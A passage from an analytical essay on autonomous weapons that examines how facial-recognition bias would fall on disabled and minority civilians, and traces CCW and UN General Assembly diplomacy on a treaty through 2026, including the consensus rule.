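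If a weapon is searching for a particular person, a false positive can lead it to attack someone else. The software scores how similar a face is to a stored one and declares a match if the score is above a set threshold. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) explains that a single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups. If strangers from one group tend to get higher similarity scores, more of them will pass the threshold, and the weapon will attack the wrong person more often.

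Recent tests still find such gaps. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), one system's false match rate was highest for Indian faces, at 8.7 times the rate for white faces, which was the lowest. The rate for women was 2.5 times the rate for men. Seven open systems had smaller gaps, with the highest group rate 2.8 to 3.6 times the lowest on photographs and 3.2 to 3.9 times on images of security-camera quality.

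A Brazilian benchmark, *UFPR-PEs* (2026), is more relevant to Muñoz's region because it uses people's own descriptions of their race or colour. On easy and medium images, recognition was almost perfect for every group. On hard images, accuracy fell for everyone and was highest for White people and lowest for Indigenous people and those who described themselves as "yellow". But in another test, in which the system also had to detect when a face was not on its list, accuracy was highest for Indigenous people. Muñoz is right that bias persists, but its size and even its direction depend on the system, the task and the image.

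### A hypothetical town

Suppose a drone scans a town with 10,000 civilians and 50 fighters. It identifies every fighter but misidentifies 1% of civilians as fighters. It would then attack 50 fighters and 100 civilians. Two thirds of its victims would be civilians, even though it classified 99% of civilians correctly, because civilians outnumber fighters by 200 to one.

Now suppose that 300 of the civilians use wheelchairs, crutches or other mobility aids, and that the drone mistakes 5% of them for fighters. The 5% is an assumption, because nobody has measured such a rate. The drone would wrongly attack 15 of them and 97 of the other 9,700 civilians. Users of mobility aids would make up 3% of the civilians but 13% of the civilians wrongly attacked.

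The designers might try to fix this by making the drone check twice and fire only if it identifies someone as a target both times. If its errors are random, a second check cuts them from 1% to 0.01%. But a crutch that resembles a rifle will probably still resemble one a minute later. If all the errors about mobility aids persist in this way, the second check will protect almost everyone else from being misidentified, but not the people who use these aids.

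| Assumption | Victims with mobility aids | Other civilian victims | Share with mobility aids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% error for everyone | 3 | 97 | 3% |
| 5% for mobility aid users, 1% for others | 15 | 97 | 13% |
| Same, with a second look that removes only random errors | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1% for everyone, all random, with a second look | Almost none | 1 | 3% |

Between the second and third rows, civilian deaths fall from 112 to 16. Military testers who reported only the average would count this as a success, yet 15 of the 16 people killed would be people with mobility aids. Muñoz's argument is therefore strongest for weapons that are accurate overall, whose average figures are the most reassuring.

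### Could better data remove the bias?

The last row of the table also supports the obvious objection that the drone's persistent errors might disappear if designers trained it on enough pictures of crutches and wheelchairs.

Díaz Figueroa and colleagues reply that adding disabled people to data sets cannot solve the problem. They quote Meredith Whittaker and colleagues at the AI Now Institute, a US research group, who argue that disability doesn't fit the rigid categories that data sets depend on. This is partly right, because disabilities vary enormously and can combine, and in a war people acquire new injuries and improvise new aids. But a drone's software can be trained to distinguish a crutch from a rifle without a category called "disabled", so better data would surely prevent some deaths.

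They take a stronger reply from the Argentine researcher Vanina Martínez, who argues that a system learns from only part of the world and cannot prepare for every situation in a war. The Brazilian results are consistent with this, since the gaps between groups appeared on the hard images, and smoke, darkness and distance would often make a weapon's images hard to read. Designers would also need to test the weapon on each group separately, in realistic conditions, to know that the bias was gone.

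Several of the harms Muñoz describes would remain even if a weapon never mistook a civilian for a fighter. A deaf person would still miss a warning, and a wheelchair user would still struggle to get away from an attack on a legitimate target nearby. Survivors with disabilities would still have trouble reaching doctors, aid and courts. Other weapons cause these harms too. During Israel's 2014 operation in Gaza, warnings by telephone and leaflet reached disabled people less often than others. The remedy is accessible warnings and better aid, whatever the weapon.

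Facial recognition that worked equally well on everybody would make deliberate abuse easier. It would help an armed group kill an Indigenous leader, or a government kill a dissident. Better data also would not resolve the objection that these weapons violate human dignity, or the question of whether police and border guards should have them.

### Bias, gender and disability in the talks

The GGE was slow to take up the subject. By 2022 Costa Rica, Panama, Peru, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay had submitted a joint working paper, which Díaz Figueroa and colleagues list among the few efforts to examine the effects on marginalised groups. They also report that no organisation of disabled people had spoken at the CCW since at least 2019.

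The rolling text from the CCW GGE on LAWS later came to cover bias. The December 2025 version includes a provision for states to do what they can to avoid or reduce "unintended bias", including bias from data sets. A separate clause covers excessive trust in machines. The draft does not mention gender, race, disability or human rights. A state could satisfy the bias clause without checking how its weapon responds to a wheelchair. Because the clause covers only "unintended" bias, it also leaves out a profile designed to pick out an ethnic group, although other rules would prohibit using such a profile against civilians.

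Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair had removed a specific reference to AI models from the bias clause. That may help, since a simple rule about height or speed can discriminate without AI. But under the clause, states only "should" act. In March 2026, Stop Killer Robots asked the GGE to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of that part of the text because it wanted the measures to become obligations themselves.

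The coalition held a side event titled "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed" on 31 August, according to UNODA. The next day Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch, urged states to keep the draft's references to bias. She also welcomed its mention of "applicable international law", which could include human rights law and so could address some of Muñoz's concerns about police and borders.

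It is unclear whether the bias clause survived the final negotiations that week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is a transcript of the meeting that prepared the November conference. In it, the GGE's chair says the agreed text contains a broad range of measures to reduce risk, while Austria's delegate complains that a few delegations forced late changes and that important paragraphs disappeared. Neither mentions bias. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have therefore yet to accept any binding duty to test these weapons for bias.

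## Is the consensus rule to blame for the lack of a treaty?

Without the consensus rule, the CCW would probably be negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by now. But the rule applies only inside that forum, and the states that want a treaty could have negotiated one elsewhere. Muñoz has criticised the CCW and also pointed to those states' role in the lack of a treaty.

### What Muñoz says about the deadlock

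Her clearest statement is a December 2022 blog post for the Forum on the Arms Trade, a network of experts. In *Discussions on autonomous weapons systems in 2023*, Muñoz Jaime (2022) wrote that the CCW proves "not fit for purpose" every time it takes up the subject. She found it "quite obvious" that negotiations on a binding instrument could not start there in the foreseeable future. She complained that heavily militarised countries and some of their allies kept calling the CCW the "only appropriate forum", and she asked whether it was worth taxpayers' money. She wrote that talks elsewhere might or might not begin in 2023, depending partly on the political will of countries with a tradition of supporting disarmament.

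The post does not mention consensus, and no known SEHLAC statement discusses the rule. But in *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges* (December 2021), the coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the rule to hold the majority "hostage". Human Rights Watch made the same complaint in 2025 and named India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main offenders.

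### How a majority lost in December 2021

The press release followed two meetings in Geneva that month. The GGE met first, under a Belgian chair, to finish its report. The Review Conference, which the CCW's members hold every five years, then had to decide what the group would do next.

Article 36, a British organisation in the coalition, thought that year's discussions had gone well because delegates had begun to share an idea of what rules might look like. On the last day of the GGE's meeting, a small group of states objected to the chair's attempts to record this shared idea. UNA-UK, another British member, says the group included the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia. Article 36 says the objectors stripped out points of agreement "until there was literally nothing left". The final report made no recommendation about a future mandate.

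At the Review Conference, most countries called for negotiations on a binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering consensus through humanitarian disarmament* (2021). The conference instead agreed on a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The talks continued without a commitment to a treaty, since "possible measures" could mean a voluntary code of conduct or nothing.

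These accounts come from campaigners, and a consensus decision leaves no vote count to check them against. The outcome is not in doubt, though, and the majority had a clear reason to accept it. The group needs consensus to keep meeting as well as to agree on rules, so a majority that rejects a weak mandate may end up with none. A government content with no new rules loses little if the talks end, so it can hold out longer.

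At the same conference, even fewer objectors blocked a discussion of the CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons. About 20 countries wanted time to review the protocol, and Ireland proposed informal consultations, but the proposal failed because Russia and Cuba opposed it (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

### The General Assembly votes, but not for a treaty

Muñoz subtitled her post "Like it or not, the issue is already out of the CCW". Events soon confirmed this. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued a communiqué in San José, Costa Rica, committing to work for the urgent negotiation of a legal instrument. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* noted that the group included Caribbean states with no representation in the CCW.

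On 1 November 2023, the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons. After voting for it, Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December as 78/241, and two more followed.

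| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | A Secretary-General's report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Encouragement to hold "further exchanges" |

The committee's 2024 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and the Assembly's 2025 figures come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). In October 2026 another resolution won 163 votes in the First Committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

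Small changes between these totals mean little. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the rise from 161 to 166 in 2024 to five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, that added their votes in the full Assembly.

A vote for one of these resolutions also isn't a vote for a treaty. None of the first three launched negotiations. The consultations of May 2025 were only for discussion, and that autumn's resolution didn't arrange any more. Stop Killer Robots called the autumn resolution a "modest approach", designed to support the GGE without prejudging the result. Members of the Assembly can outvote Russia, but they haven't voted to open treaty talks.

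The Assembly may still have influenced the talks in Geneva. On 17 November 2023, 16 days after the First Committee's vote, the CCW's members gave the GGE up to 20 days of meetings over two years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). That wording was more definite than the "possible measures" of 2021. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that governments wanted to show that the older forum could still make progress.

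### A larger majority, and the same obstacle

Support for negotiations grew quickly under the new mandate. In September 2025, 42 states told the GGE that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiating. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 39 CCW members and three observers, Kiribati, Samoa and Thailand. The members included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so the demand no longer came only from countries with small armies. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United Kingdom were not on the list.

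A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations. Of these, 70 were CCW members, or 55% of the convention's 128 members.

When the GGE agreed its final text in September 2026, the Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, welcomed a consensus of 128 states, The Express Tribune reported. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium had warned against a "consensus spree", in which delegates would delete paragraph after paragraph until nobody objected. Løvold thinks that is roughly what happened, and blames the United States and Russia for the "heavily watered-down" result.

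The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a clear majority backed them. About a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations in one year. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and most of the decisive bargaining took place in private. Løvold describes how the mandate shrank.

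| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", which few delegates understood |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
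| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

Treaty supporters made several more concessions between Friday afternoon and 2:00 on Saturday. They first gave up the word "protocol", then the presumption that the result would be a protocol. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept negotiations of any kind.

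Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and some of his details come from hallway conversations. But news organisations confirm the main points. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, while Russia raised procedural objections and repeated that existing law is enough. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also names Israel as an opponent.

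The GGE will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it should be binding. They will again decide by consensus, so any one state can block a binding instrument.

The Swiss ambassador who presided, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They have some grounds for this, since the GGE's task progressed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and "an instrument" in 2026. But Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". States took five years to agree that they were working on an instrument of some kind,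 and they missed the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for launching negotiations.

Muñoz's forecast has therefore held for four years.

### Would a vote have produced a treaty?

If the CCW decided by simple majority, the 70 members that wanted negotiations in September 2026 could have started them. A two-thirds rule would have required 86. The count of 98 states that Stop Killer Robots published in November suggests that a two-thirds majority might have been possible too, but it includes governments that were only "open to" a binding instrument.

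A vote would not have forced Russia to accept new rules, because each CCW protocol binds only the states that agree to be bound by it. Russia could have let the others negotiate and then stayed out. Instead, its veto stopped them from making rules for themselves within the convention, which is a better argument against the consensus rule than the size of the majority.

The CCW has produced law by consensus before. Its members banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before such weapons had spread, and in 2003 they agreed on a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions. No major power cared enough to block either. Consensus leads to deadlock when a powerful state has a strong interest in the weapon, as several do in autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2022) lists the consensus rule as only one of the forum's defects, along with its members' lack of a common purpose and the absence of deadlines.

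Campaigners have also benefited from the rule. In 2011 the United States and others wanted a CCW protocol that would have allowed armies to keep some cluster munitions. About 50 states, most of them already committed to a complete ban, refused to join the consensus, and the protocol failed.

### What leaving achieved for mines and cluster munitions

That complete ban existed because its supporters had negotiated it outside the CCW. Supporters of the earlier ban on antipersonnel mines had done the same. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened the rules on mines without banning them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed it in Ottawa 14 months later. After the CCW's members failed to agree on negotiations about cluster munitions in November 2006, Norway started a separate process that produced a treaty in 18 months. By comparison, states have discussed autonomous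 weapons in the CCW for twelve years.

The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of both treaties. Except for Pakistan, which now supports negotiations, these are largely the countries whose participation would matter most in a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The treaties changed what their members do. Members of the mine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and by the end of 2023 members of the cluster munitions treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, partly because of clearance work that the mine treaty requires and encourages. Casualties rose again with later wars.

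A treaty's effect on countries that haven't joined it is less certain. For three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, US forces laid almost no antipersonnel mines, although no treaty prohibited them from doing so. Campaigners attribute such restraint to stigma, which probably contributed, but the United States also fought few wars in which it needed to hold a front line. It sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons extensively there.

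Fear of Russia has also weakened the treaties by leading members to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty, and Lithuania also left the cluster munitions treaty. That year Mexico complained at the UN that states were abandoning bans on whole classes of weapons and setting a dangerous precedent.

### The case for staying in Geneva

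The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW. A treaty without them might bind few of the states that build autonomous weapons and could give them an excuse to stop discussing the subject in Geneva. Muñoz and Díaz cite the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as an example of Latin American leadership. States adopted that treaty by vote, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

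Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than mines. Anyone who finds a mine can see what it is, but a drone can look the same whether an operator or its software approves each attack. A government outside the treaty could therefore deny that it had used the weapon autonomously.

Campaigners reply that the CCW does not bind the main military powers either. If Russia must agree to every word, the result will contain only terms Russia already finds acceptable. The Associated Press also said that any deal there was likely to be limited to weak terms that all countries could accept. Campaigners argue that a strong treaty with fewer members would at least bind its members and set a standard for judging other countries.

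This reply applies particularly well to the danger that Muñoz and Díaz see in Latin America, where security forces might buy foreign weapons. If the buyers joined a treaty that banned them from acquiring such weapons, the treaty would reduce that danger even if every major producer stayed out. It would do much less to protect people from an attack by a non-member country.

Supporters could also try Geneva first and then go to the General Assembly. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference. Within a week, its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Supporters of a treaty on killer robots could do the same if the GGE produced a good draft and one or two states rejected it. This would be less useful if the objectors had already removed the prohibitions from the draft, as Russia did with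 the mandate in November.

The consensus rule therefore does not prevent a treaty outside the CCW. In November 2026, the seven states that wanted negotiations brought their proposal to the CCW, where Russia could block it, because they reasonably hoped to include the countries that build these weapons. Whether they now try a forum where they can outvote Russia depends on the political will of governments that already support disarmament, a factor Muñoz identified in 2022.
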